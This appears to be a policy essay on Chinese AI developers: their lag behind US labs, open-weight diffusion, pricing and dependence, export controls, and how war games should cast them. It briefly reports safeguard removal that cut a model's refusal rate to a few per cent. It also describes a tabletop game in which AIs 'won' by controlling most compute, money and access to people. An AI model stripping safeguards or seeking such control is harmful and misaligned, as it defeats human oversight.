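No good criterion makes DeepSeek the only live player among Chinese developers. Moonshot has a better claim than DeepSeek on current capability and also meets a test of originality, which ByteDance might meet too if its language models turn out to be strong. The shock that R1 caused in 2025 shows only that DeepSeek mattered then. On the narrow reading of the claim, it is still reasonable to dismiss trailing companies such as Baidu and 01.AI for now, because they have shown neither recent leading results nor methods that others have adopted.

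This evidence also counts against a simple version of premise 2, in which Chinese developers can only copy. It doesn't show that any of them will overtake the American leaders. But Moonshot and DeepSeek have both changed their methods substantially within a year, so forecasts that only extend their past lag are less reliable for them than for a developer following a script.

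## How a developer behind the frontier can still matter

A developer that trails the leaders can still give powerful abilities to people the leaders would turn away, take customers from the leaders by charging less, make foreign companies depend on its models, and change the decisions of its rivals and their governments. Premise 3 of the case against Chinese developers is that a trailing developer does not affect the outcome of the race. This is most plausible if the outcome means only which company first builds the most capable model.

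### Spread of capability

A company that sells access to a closed model can refuse requests, watch for misuse, ban customers and withdraw the model. It gives up all these controls when it publishes the weights. Anyone who has downloaded a copy can keep it and train it to stop refusing, which can be cheap. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that work costing an estimated $4,400 cut one Chinese model's refusal rate from roughly 95 per cent to between 3 and 6 per cent.

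Nobody can recall published weights, so the lag between closed and open-weight models is the time defenders have to prepare. If a guarded model gains an ability in April and an open-weight model matches it in September, defenders have five months to fix the weaknesses these models can find. UK AISI estimates the lag in cybersecurity at four to seven months. Defenders without access to the guarded model may have less time, because they can't use it to find their own weaknesses.

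The April-to-September example resembles a reported case. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China reported in November that in September an American developer had found Z.ai's newest open-weight model comparable to Mythos Preview at building complete cyberattacks on its own (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview five months before that finding because of such abilities. The American developer competes with Z.ai, but its finding is consistent with UK AISI's later result for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which trailed a comparable closed model by about four months.

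Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in issue 465 of his newsletter, *Import AI*, that most ideas about AI policy assume a small number of companies whose services can be controlled. He argues that models such as K3 "completely change this", though he also expects them to bring great benefits. Anthropic sells closed models, so Clark has an interest in the comparison.

It is harder to show that any one developer makes much difference. Z.ai, Moonshot and DeepSeek all published strong models within a few months of one another in 2026, so if one of them had kept its weights secret, attackers would soon have had a similar model anyway. The Chinese developers matter more as a group. In one ranking that the House chairmen used, the best American open-weight model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones.

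Attackers also may not need a frontier model. The chairmen cite public reports that someone broke into several large South Korean banks in the autumn with a Chinese-made hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. If so, a model well behind the frontier was good enough. Defenders can use open-weight models too, and the largest ones need expensive hardware. The effect on security therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders use the models better, as well as on how far the models lag.

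### Price and revenue

A model that is good enough for routine work can take customers from a better but more expensive one. If American labs earn less as a result, or investors expect them to, the labs may have less money for chips and research. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, published the week of K3's release, points out that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to go public at valuations that depend on frontier AI staying scarce and lucrative. One investor told Axios that open models might eventually handle 95 per cent of businesses' queries.

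The difference in price can be large. In January 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored the same on the Artificial Analysis index, but a million tokens cost $1.20 from Moonshot and $4.81 from OpenAI, according to *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress. In September the browser maker Mozilla compared the best open model with two closed ones. The open model was three index points behind the leader at 60 per cent of its price, and two points behind Fable 5 at 30 per cent of Fable 5's price, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. By those figures the closed leader cost half as much as Fable 5, so American companies were also undercutting one another. Mozilla promotes open models, and its chief technology officer has described Mozilla's report as partly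 advocacy.

Chinese models are also popular, but the measures of popularity differ widely. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.1 quadrillion tokens that passed through its marketplace in the year to November. 凤凰网's *OpenRouter年度报告* (2026) breaks down the open-weight models in that study, and 陈's *Chinas Große Sprachmodelle bauen ihren Vorsprung bei der API-Nutzung aus* (2026) gives figures for one week in November. 虎嗅网's *从1%到69%，美国AI对中国开源模型的依赖有多深？* (2026) summarises an essay by two partners at the investment firm Sequoia, which gives a figure for adaptations, versions that others have trained further for their own purposes.

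| Measure | Chinese share | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from the leading site for open models, over a year | 41% | House report, in Bot Mutiny |
| New adaptations of open models, February 2026 | 69% for Alibaba's Qwen alone | 虎嗅网 |
| Tokens processed by open-weight models on OpenRouter | 83% for seven Chinese developers | 凤凰网 |
| All tokens on OpenRouter, 16–22 November 2026 | At least 53% | Calculated from 陈 |
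| Spending on OpenRouter for writing software | 10% for Kimi K3.1 Pro, against 22% for Claude Opus 5.5 | 陈 |

None of these figures measures how much useful work the models do. A company can download a model once and serve millions of people with it, or download it many times for tests and never use it. Token counts favour models that run agents, because agents reread much of their own work. In October the average request from an agent on OpenRouter contained about 86,200 tokens, roughly 24 times as many as the average request from a person. In November agents accounted for 79 per cent of the tokens but only 54 per cent of the spending.

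A single cheap model can also account for much of the total. In the November week, two versions of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash processed 80.5 trillion tokens, or 38 per cent of everything on the marketplace. The House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026) cites reports that Chinese models' share of AI work worldwide rose from 1 to 30 per cent in about a year. Those figures can only be rough guesses, because nobody can count the work companies do on their own servers.

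Spending is a better guide to revenue, and it is less alarming for American labs. Between early January and late November, the average price of a paid token on OpenRouter fell 84 per cent, from 88 to 14 cents per million. But customers bought 52 times as many paid tokens, so total spending rose to 8.4 times its earlier level. American developers would have earned less on the marketplace only if their share of spending had fallen below an eighth of its earlier level. That seems unlikely, since one Claude model has 22 per cent of the largest category.

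Chinese competition didn't directly cause most of the fall in price either. OpenRouter attributes 28 per cent of the fall to customers moving to cheaper open-weight models, 33 per cent to greater reuse of stored input, and 16 per cent to a higher proportion of input tokens, which are cheaper than output tokens. Chinese models may also have contributed indirectly by forcing rivals to cut their prices, but these figures can't show how much.

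It is unclear whether Chinese companies can keep their prices this low. The House chairmen write that China's leading developers are making heavy losses with state support. *Latest open artifacts (#25)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) cites estimates that DeepSeek keeps up to 90 per cent of what it charges for tokens after paying to produce them. Both could be true, because that margin excludes research, training and salaries. In October DeepSeek published the software it uses to serve its models, so other hosting companies can now cut their costs. Prices for DeepSeek's models could therefore stay low even if DeepSeek needed to earn more.

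Cheap Chinese models have clearly put pressure on prices, but there is no good evidence yet that they have reduced what American labs can invest. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and many large customers buy directly from the labs. The pressure could even speed up progress at the frontier. If customers buy routine work from the cheapest supplier, the American labs' best way to keep charging high prices is to offer abilities that nobody else has.

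### Dependence

On 20 November 2026, House chairmen Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, both Republicans, published the results of a seven-month investigation into American companies' use of Chinese models. They compared these models with equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which spread through American telephone networks because it was cheap and worked well. Congress later had to set aside $5 billion to remove and replace Chinese equipment.

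The investigation looked closely at three companies. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives details:

- Airbnb uses adapted versions of Alibaba's Qwen for an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and to summarise about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- DoorDash, a food-delivery company, has approved and deployed 25 families of Chinese models that each cost at least $5,000 to run.
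- Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its own Composer 2 model on one from Moonshot. This became public only when an independent developer noticed.

Composer 2 shows how a trailing developer can create new competitors for the leaders. According to Semafor's *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI*, Anysphere says the model performs comparably to top models from OpenAI and Anthropic at a fraction of the cost. Anysphere did not need to train a large model from scratch, because Moonshot had already done so and published the weights.

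Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the chairmen make 12 recommendations. They want Washington to support American open-weight models, keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and require an "AI bill of materials" so buyers can see which models a product contains.

The comparison with Huawei overstates how much these companies depend on Chinese developers. DoorDash told the investigators that it could switch away from most of the models almost immediately, but that replacing one that is part of a larger system could take up to six months. Airbnb and DoorDash have never paid a Chinese developer, and Airbnb runs its models on American servers. Alibaba can't switch off a copy of Qwen that Airbnb already has. It could charge for the next version or refuse to publish it, and the chairmen point to new licences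 that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. But a customer could keep using the old model while it looked for another supplier.

Hidden flaws are a more serious concern, because a company can keep using a flawed model without knowing it. The chairmen cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. But such flaws are a safety problem with particular models, and would matter even if the company could replace those models in a day.

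Luong argues that wide use could also help China because Chinese factories, logistics networks and robots that run on cheap open models produce specialised data, which developers then use to improve the models. This is plausible inside China, where companies can arrange to share data with developers. It works much less well abroad, because a foreign company that runs Qwen on its own servers doesn't have to send Alibaba any data. Factory data would also help more with robotics and manufacturing than with the mathematics and software research that matter most at the frontier.

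The Department of Homeland Security has ordered federal civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and to remove them from their systems. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order is dated 24 July 2026, although the department did not publish it in the Federal Register until 20 October. The order exempts national security systems, and agencies can ask for exceptions. The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026) notes that private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek's models.

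The order also covers other companies' products if they were "developed using DeepSeek implementations". Brand and Lambert say it is unclear whether this includes models that learned from DeepSeek's outputs. Nvidia has long used DeepSeek's models to train its Nemotron models, so a broad reading could exclude an American company's products from government work. The order applies to no other Chinese developer, even though the American products that worried the House chairmen contain models from Alibaba and Moonshot. It therefore singles out DeepSeek, much as people who disregard the rest of the field do.

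### Effect on rivals' decisions

A trailing developer can also change what its rivals do by appearing to be close behind. American labs might test a model less thoroughly, release it sooner or refuse to slow down because they think a Chinese competitor is about to catch up. Officials might relax rules for the same reason. These decisions depend on how large people believe the gap is, so a misleading benchmark can have as much effect as a real advance.

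If Zvi Mowshowitz is right that DeepSeek's R1 led American labs to release models sooner, it is the clearest case of labs changing their plans. But this is one commentator's interpretation, and the American labs were also competing with one another at the time.

The reaction to K3 was intense, but its effect on the labs is harder to trace. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, told Axios that the American labs were "clearly terrified", but he doesn't work for one of them. Axios describes American companies as fighting back with open releases. That week, the start-up Thinking Machines published its first open-weight model, and SpaceX's AI division published the software behind its coding agent. A company can't train a large model in a few days, so Thinking Machines must have begun well before K3 appeared, perhaps in response to the earlier success of Chinese open models.

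The effect on politicians is better documented. In July the House committees extended their investigation to DoorDash. By September, Congress was advancing a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). In November two senior House Republicans urged President Trump to support low-cost American models, as The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models* reports. In their report, the chairmen say Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in areas such as cybersecurity.

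These measures are mostly about price, openness and security. They would help America compete in cheap models, but they don't require anyone to build more capable ones sooner. The DeepSeek order is not good evidence of a reaction to K3 either. It came eight days after K3's release, but it followed a federal security council's recommendation, which would normally take longer than that to prepare.

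There is no well-documented case of an American lab rejecting a pause because of K3. In December, five months after K3's release, senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic were still publicly discussing shared limits on their models. But the pressure to keep going could become much stronger if a pause were about to happen. *AI 2027* describes a scenario in which the leading American company has to decide whether to slow down with a Chinese rival only months behind, and in one of the scenario's two endings the company carries on.

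People who use the gap to argue against a pause often quote the backward lag when they should quote the forward lag, which is the time a Chinese developer would need to catch up if the American leaders stopped improving their models. On the rough estimate for Fable 5.2, the forward lag was about twice K3's backward lag, so using the backward lag would make a pause look about twice as risky as that estimate suggests.

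### Could a lead of a few months be decisive?

The best argument for premise 3 is that AI could speed up AI research. Suppose a leading lab's models make its researchers much more productive, and the researchers then build better models, which speed up the work again. A lead of a few months could then become a very large difference in ability. The leader might use that difference to gain a lasting advantage, such as much better chips or military technology, before anyone caught up. Followers could also lose their customers and investors and drop out.

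The arithmetic shows how much this depends on the size of the speed-up. If a follower stays five months behind the leaders on the same path, the capability gap always equals the leaders' last five months of progress. The table again treats five ECI points as a doubling of the length of task a model can complete.

| Leaders' pace | Gap for a five-month lag | Leaders' tasks are longer by a factor of |
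|---|---|---|
| 14 points a year (recent trend) | 5.8 points | 2.2 |
| 28 points a year (twice as fast) | 11.7 points | 5 |
| 56 points a year (four times as fast) | 23.3 points | 25 |

At twice the recent pace, a five-month lag would be about as large as the gap between K3 and GPT-6 Astra. That is a serious disadvantage, but K3 was still useful enough to win customers and worry politicians. At four times the pace, the lag would be about as large as the gap between DeepSeek's R1 and Fable 5, and the follower's product would seem as dated as R1 does now. The relation between ECI points and task length may not hold that far, so the last row is especially uncertain.

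METR's investigation of Anthropic suggests that the leaders may already be in the second row. But according to Bot Mutiny, METR says Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't properly check the estimate.

However, followers have recovered from long lags before. China's lag fell from almost 15 months behind GPT-4 to about five months for K3. Earlier advances also didn't stay secret for long. DeepSeek published a working method for training reasoning models about four months after OpenAI released its first one. Researchers change jobs, companies publish papers, and customers can distil any model they can use. If the leaders' discoveries keep spreading in these ways, followers will also have more to copy when the leaders advance faster.

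However, all of those examples involve models that the leaders had released. DeepSeek knew that reasoning models worked because OpenAI was selling one. A lab whose best model was speeding up its own research would have a strong reason to keep it private, and rivals could then neither distil it nor see what it could do. They would have to rely on their own experiments, staff who changed jobs, or theft. DeepSeek researchers reportedly estimated that losing distillation would increase their lag to about nine months, which suggests that followers could survive the loss at the present pace of progress. If progress were four times as fast, however, a nine-month lag would be a gap of 42 points.

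Followers can also use their own models for research. Clark describes two demonstrations by Moonshot. In one, K3 wrote a compiler to translate code into instructions for AI chips, and it matched or beat established compilers on the supported tests. In the other, K3 spent 48 hours designing a small chip to run a tiny model, using open-source tools and an old manufacturing standard. Moonshot does not say that it used either in its own production work, but the demonstrations suggest that a Chinese developer could get some of the same speed-up once its models were capable enough. The lag might then stay at five months or grow, depending largely on whether the developer had enough chips to test the extra ideas.

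A few months' lead is therefore probably not decisive while AI only doubles the pace of progress and the leaders keep releasing their best models. It could become decisive if the speed-up were several times larger, the leaders stopped releasing their best models, and Chinese developers remained short of chips. Premise 3 might then hold for the race to automate AI research, but it would still be wrong about security, because the weights that Chinese developers had already published would remain in use.

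## Choosing the actors in scenarios and war games

A company can matter in the real world and still not need its own player in a war game. Premise 4 of the case against Chinese developers is that scenarios and games can leave out all of them, except possibly DeepSeek. Whether a game can do this depends on how good each company's models are, but also on the game's subject, the period it covers and who would really make the decisions.

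### What a role costs and what it adds

Many war games about AI are tabletop exercises, in which people play governments, companies or other actors and talk through their moves. Every role needs a player, a briefing and some of the available time. If players share two hours of discussion equally, each gets 15 minutes in a game of eight but only ten in a game of twelve. Organisers also have to keep track of private deals between players, and the number of pairs who might make one grows faster than the number of roles. A game with n roles has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, which is 28 for eight roles and 66 for twelve.

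Existing games vary widely in size. Aerospace describes a game it co-hosted, designed by the investment firm Lux Capital, in which eight players ran AI companies or government bodies over four rounds. *Thoughts on AI Safety Megagame Design* describes The Endgame, in which about 40 people played actors such as OpenAI, Anthropic, venture capitalists and the Chinese government. Forty separate roles would make 780 pairs, so the organisers of a game that size can't follow most of the conversations. Readers of written scenarios can also keep track of only so many companies.

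Despite these drawbacks, organisers get decisions they would not have written themselves. *A Wargame to Take Taiwan, from China's Perspective* (Michaels and Williams, 2025), for example, describes a game in which 25 experts, most of them based in the United States, spent two days planning China's seizure of Taiwan. Most participants had expected China to begin by attacking American forces, as it often does in American war games. Once they had to plan the operation themselves, they saw little sense in such an attack, because the United States might stay out of the war if China didn't attack it first. They found it more plausible that China would strike Taiwan's military and offer generous terms of surrender.

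The game showed that a standard script had missed a reasonable option. It doesn't show what Beijing would do, because the players had no access to secret Chinese plans, and Michaels and Williams admit that they may have overcorrected for American misunderstandings.

Assigning a player to an actor adds most when the actor's choices are hard to predict. If a developer reliably repeats what the leaders did five months earlier, organisers can script its moves in advance.

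### How existing exercises represent China

*AI 2027* uses a fictional company, DeepCent, as China's leading AI developer. According to a footnote, DeepSeek, Tencent, Alibaba and others all had strong projects, and the scenario avoids singling one out. DeepCent therefore stands for several real organisations. The Chinese state is also a major actor in the scenario. It sends all of China's new AI chips to a single site, the Centralized Development Zone, which ends up with about 10 per cent of the world's AI compute, roughly as much as one top American lab.

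In other exercises, nobody plays China. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of an exercise at the research organisation RAND. The players were senior American officials advising the president on a crisis, so other countries' actions came from the scenario. This design suits an exercise about how Washington makes decisions, but it can't reveal a Chinese move that the organisers hadn't thought of.

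*Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington, describes a war game held on 21 July 2026 and set during a crisis over Taiwan in 2027. Members of two House committees played the United States. An AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations played China. Each side divided a limited number of tokens among ten targets, such as ports, railways and logistics software, and won a target by having three more tokens there than its opponent. The agent first attacked West Coast ports, causing three to five days of disruption. It then attacked targets that the Americans had left exposed, ending with the AI software that schedules cargo.

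CSIS thinks the agent made the game more realistic, and organizers can use an AI player when no expert is available. *Snow Globe Multi-Player AI System* (Brennan, Grunspan and colleagues, 2025) describes a related research project by the CIA and the investment firm In-Q-Tel on combining people with conversational AI. But an agent trained on past operations is a better guide to China's known methods than to a decision without precedent, such as whether to accept a pause in AI development. The CSIS game had no Chinese company and didn't need one, because no developer's choice would have made much difference in a three-move contest over American ports and freight.

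The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, also runs a tabletop exercise. Its roles have included the American and Chinese governments, frontier labs, the AI safety community, Europe and the AIs themselves. In one game, the American government was unusually competent and worried about AI, and it led an international agreement to pause. The humans won easily. The AIs won easily in another game, called "Optimal China", in which the Chinese government was the competent and worried one.

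The difference lay mostly in bargaining power. When Washington proposed a pause, Beijing had good reason to accept almost any deal that gave it a share of the future, because it would probably lose the race otherwise. Beijing had little to offer when it proposed a pause to an American government that was ahead in compute and unconcerned about losing control of AI. It couldn't even win over Brazil. The story also began only about nine months before superintelligence, which left China little time. Two games are weak evidence, and a bolder Chinese player might have done better, but the result suggests that the starting date and the balance of compute can matter more than the number of Chinese roles. In "Optimal China", the five largest groups of AIs controlled roughly 90 per cent of the world's compute, money and access to powerful people. AIs in the hands of the general public didn't change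 the outcome, though they might have if there had been a pause.

Among these examples, a real Chinese company is central only in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*, a set of three scenarios from July 2026. In each, Z.ai builds a fictional model, GLM 6, that is as good at cyberattacks as Anthropic's Mythos. ChinaTalk says the developer could just as well be Moonshot, DeepSeek or Alibaba. What differs between the scenarios is who controls access to the model. Four members of the team gave odds for each:

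| Scenario | Who controls access | Range of odds | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z.ai publishes the weights | Z.ai, until the government tightens the rules for later models | 20–45% | 32.5% |
| Ministries and trusted companies get the model first, the public much later | Z.ai and regulators together | 25–65% | 45% |
| The state keeps the full model and the public gets a weakened one | The state | 10–45% | 22.5% |

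On average, the four put the chance that the state has a large say before the public gets the model at about two in three. Events since July look more like the open-release scenario. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro, which roughly matches Mythos 5 in simulated cyberattacks. However, a secret model would leave little public trace, so the third scenario could also be under way.

### Who decides for a Chinese developer

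If the state makes the important decisions, a separate player for the company will have little to do. Beijing's influence over releases grew in October 2026, but it is more limited than some reactions suggested.

On 16 October China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue. The official announcement, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), lists 23 of them under AI, covering large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the catalogue bans the export of some technologies and restricts the export of a longer list of others.

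Brand and Lambert describe the proposal as requiring government approval before frontier models go abroad, but they think people overreacted to it. The details support them. 谢 and 黄 (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, and Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) explain how the rules would treat different ways of going abroad:

| What the company does | Treatment under the proposal |
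|---|---|
| Sells access to a model in China through an API, website or app | Outside the controls |
| Shares technology that is already public | Outside the controls |
| Publishes new AI technology as open source | Automatic licence |
| Runs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| Installs a restricted model on other systems abroad | Covered by the export controls |
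| Exports technology for AI-driven generation of malicious code | Prohibited |

The commerce ministry's spokesperson said in ifeng's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026) that a company would usually receive an automatic licence as soon as it applied. The spokesperson also said that the ministries had consulted major companies before drafting the list. Some observers whom Brand and Lambert trust think the main purpose is to prevent sales of Chinese AI companies to Western buyers, as with the start-up Manus.

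The proposal could still give Beijing more control over releases later. A company that needs an automatic licence has to tell the government what it is exporting, and the government could stop granting the licence automatically. The prohibition might also cover a general-purpose model that was good enough at writing malware. The public could comment on the proposal until 15 November, but one part took effect immediately. Until the final list is in force, exporters must register any transfer of the listed technologies in advance.

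There are other signs of state involvement. In July Reuters reported that officials had talked with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Moonshot released K3 nine days after that report, and a ChinaTalk writer saw no sign that officials had examined the model closely. On 22 October a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had won approval for worldwide use of their models. AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) included no confirmation from either company. If the post is right, official approval matters but can come quickly.

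For now, game designers can reasonably assume that Chinese developers decide what to train and usually when to release it, and that Beijing could stop a release it considered dangerous. The government would decide on any pause. In September, the United States and China set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI, according to AsiaOne. American companies aren't entirely free to release models either. ChinaTalk describes Washington's response to Mythos as a form of compulsory approval for frontier models. A game that lets OpenAI release whatever it likes but requires Moonshot to get permission would exaggerate the difference between the two countries.

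### A test for inclusion

Organisers can ask four questions about each possible actor:

1. Could it reach the capability that matters before the game's story ends?
2. Would it make the important decisions itself?
3. Would a different choice by this actor change the outcome?
4. Could another role or a scripted event represent it well enough?

An actor needs its own player only if the answer to the first three questions is yes and the answer to the fourth is no. If the state would make the decisions, the company can be an adviser on the government's team. If the actor could change the outcome but has only one important move, the organisers can write that move as an event and announce it at a suitable time.

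The capability in the first question depends on the game. In a crisis over an open-weight release, it is the ability to carry out serious cyberattacks, which K3.1 Pro already has. In a race to automate AI research, it is the ability to greatly speed up building the next models. Suppose such a game starts in December 2026 and covers nine months. On the rough estimate based on K3's score, a Chinese developer would match Fable 5.2 in late September 2027, just after the game ends. It would probably not take the lead but could come close to the level at which the leaders' models are already speeding up research.

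The next table applies the test to three imaginary games. The verdicts are judgements based on the four questions and don't come from any published exercise. The race covers nine months, the crisis covers one, starting shortly before the release, and the talks cover three. "Shared role" means that a developer is played as part of one composite Chinese developer.

| Actor | Race to automated AI research | Crisis over an open-weight release | Talks on a pause |
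|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Shared role: strong methods, few chips | Event: publishes a similar model soon after | Adviser to Beijing |
| Moonshot AI | Shared role: strong recent models, chips abroad at risk | Player: decides whether to publish | Event: a new release unsettles the talks |
| Z.ai | Shared role: close behind the Chinese leaders | Alternative to Moonshot as the releasing company | Event: as for Moonshot |
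| Alibaba | Shared role: strong models and plenty of money | Event: decides to keep its next model closed | Adviser to Beijing |
| ByteDance | Second company role, if there is room: far more compute than DeepSeek | Leave out: no independent evidence that it has the capability | Adviser to Beijing: has a lot of compute to limit |
| Minor developer, such as 01.AI | Leave out: too far behind | Event: removes the safeguards from another company's model | Event: suspected breach of a pause |
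| Chinese government | Player: can pool chips and researchers | Player: can block a release beforehand | Player: conducts the talks |

The race needs two or three Chinese players, the crisis two and the talks one. DeepSeek doesn't get its own player in any of them. It clearly matters in the race, but so do three other companies with similar goals, and separate players for each would spend much of the game making similar decisions. An organiser who wanted a real company instead of a composite could reasonably choose DeepSeek for its original methods or Moonshot for its more capable models, but would need a reason for the choice, because applying the four questions doesn't automatically lead to DeepSeek.

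Whether Z.ai needs its own role can depend heavily on the game. In a crisis game, it could be the company whose decision starts the crisis, as in ChinaTalk's scenarios. In a race game, its choices overlap with those of Moonshot and DeepSeek, so it can share a role with them. In a game about talks, the government decides whether to sign, and Z.ai matters mainly if it releases something at an awkward moment.

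The verdicts also depend on when the story begins. If the crisis starts after the weights are public, the developer has already made its most important decision and can't reverse it, so designers can treat the release as an event and include one fewer player. The time span matters even more in a game about carrying out a pause. If the American leaders stopped at Fable 5.2's level while Chinese developers kept going, a Chinese developer might catch up within a year. A game that covers a full year of such a pause should have at least one Chinese company as a player, because that company could take the lead before the story ends.

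The same questions apply to American companies. xAI and Meta also trail the leaders, and in a short race they could share a role as the Chinese developers do. They would deserve separate players in a game about access to chips, since they can buy more chips than Chinese start-ups can.

### Composite actors

Combining several companies into one composite actor requires fewer players and spares the organisers from guessing which company will lead. A composite is especially useful for representing Chinese developers because the lead among them has changed so often. But it involves assumptions that players may not notice.

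A composite Chinese developer can wrongly imply that the companies' strengths add up. A careless one might have Moonshot's models, DeepSeek's methods and ByteDance's chips, which no real company has. Even pooling the chips might achieve less than it seems. The Center for Technology & Statecraft estimates that if OpenAI had 100 units of compute at the end of 2026, ByteDance's research team would have about 20 and DeepSeek fewer than three. ByteDance plus five companies of DeepSeek's size would therefore have about 34 units. Alibaba and Tencent may well have more than DeepSeek, so a merger that included them could do better, but merging a few start-ups would not match one American leader.

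*AI 2027* makes its large concentration of Chinese compute plausible by having the state direct new chips to one site. A game can let the Chinese government's player make that important decision. There are real precedents on a smaller scale. MERICS, a German research institute that studies China, describes several official projects to make better use of the country's scarce compute, including one led by the state-backed Peng Cheng Lab. It says coordination will be key to avoiding fragmentation and waste. In ChinaTalk's secret-model scenario, Beijing helps persuade other developers to hand compute to Z.ai. Those companies would lose their own research plans, so in a game the merger should take time and lose Beijing some cooperation.

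A composite role also hides rivalry between Chinese companies. If Moonshot and Z.ai share a role, nobody plays the company that rushes out a model because a Chinese competitor has just beaten it. Competition within China could affect a pause as much as competition with the United States does.

Finally, a composite can make China's effort look easier to stop than it is. If American sanctions cripple DeepCent, the game has no other leading Chinese developer, whereas in reality another company would probably take its place, as Moonshot did when DeepSeek's V4 Pro disappointed. A game could reflect this by letting the composite continue after such a setback but adding two months to its lag, roughly the difference between the two companies at the time. That figure comes from a single case, so organisers should try other values.

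The simplest safeguard is to write the composite's assumptions on its role card. On the card, the organisers can give the composite the chips and staff of one named company, list the other companies it represents, and specify what has to happen before it can use their resources. If two of those companies would plainly make different choices, the organisers can split the role for that decision.

A set of scenarios can also vary the number of developers. CFG, a European think tank, built five core scenarios around whether AI research speeds itself up and whether one actor dominates or several compete. Comparing scenarios like these shows whether a policy works only when China has a single leading developer. An organiser can't learn this by using the same composite actor in every game.

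### Leaving a company out or crowding the game

Organisers who rely on players' feedback will tend to include too few actors. If four Chinese developers have nothing to do, the players will be bored and will say so afterwards. But nothing in the game will reveal that the organisers left out a company that would have changed the outcome.

Forecasts of each company's progress can produce the same mistake. Based on M3's ECI score in June 2026, MiniMax would have needed until February 2027 to reach the level of Moonshot's K3 if it improved at the leaders' usual pace. An organiser could reasonably have left MiniMax out of a game covering the rest of 2026, but that would have been a mistake, at least by the Artificial Analysis index, on which MiniMax's M4 drew level with Moonshot in December.

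Giving every minor developer its own role would add too many players. If each of eight such developers had an independent 5 per cent chance of doing something important during the game, the chance that at least one did would be 34 per cent. In practice it would probably be lower, because the developers share the same chip shortage. That chance is too high to ignore, but it doesn't justify eight extra players, most of whom would probably have nothing important to do.

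A single wild-card player covers most of this risk by representing any Chinese developer without its own role. The player has a few moves, such as publishing an unexpectedly strong model, copying a leader's method or selling itself to a larger company. When the player acts, the organisers can pick the company at random. The choice affects how other players can respond. For example, Z.ai is already on an American export blacklist, as Brand and Lambert note, so Washington has fewer new threats to use against it. Between moves, the player can advise the Chinese government's team.

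The wild card should sometimes fail. If a secret Chinese breakthrough happens in every game, players will start to plan for it, and the exercise will exaggerate how often it occurs. The organisers can set the odds beforehand and roll a die. They can also repeat the game with different casts, which is often better than trying to fit everyone into one session. Predd and colleagues had six runs of one scenario to compare. An organiser with as many sessions could use a composite Chinese developer in three and separate companies in the others, then check whether the Americans' decisions changed. If they didn't, the smaller cast is good enough for that question. The organisers would have to allow for differences between groups of players before attributing any change to the cast.

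The choice of actors also needs regular review. Intelligence Rising, an established tabletop game about an AI race between states and companies, has used Baidu as a Chinese developer. Baidu would be a strange choice for a race set in December 2026, when its models rank well behind those of the Chinese leaders. The game simulated by DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L had DeepSeek as its only Chinese company, and organisers who reuse it should now consider Moonshot or a composite Chinese developer instead.

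But organisers shouldn't replace a company every time the rankings change. On 20 October 2026, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.6-Pro was the top open model on Artificial Analysis, according to Brand and Lambert. Within a week, Moonshot released K3.1 Pro and Artificial Analysis switched to its harder index, and by December Xiaomi was outside the top twenty. An organiser who followed the rankings and gave Xiaomi its own player in October would have had to brief a new player within weeks.

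Reviewing the actors every three months, and again shortly before a game, would catch most changes without requiring a review after every release. A company could move from the wild card to the composite when it ranks first among Chinese developers on a broad index that includes unpublished questions. It should get its own player only if its choices also differ from those of the companies already in the game. The organisers should check government rules as well as the rankings. For example, if Beijing starts refusing licences for open-weight models, the government will make the decision that opens the crisis game, and Moonshot's player can become an adviser.
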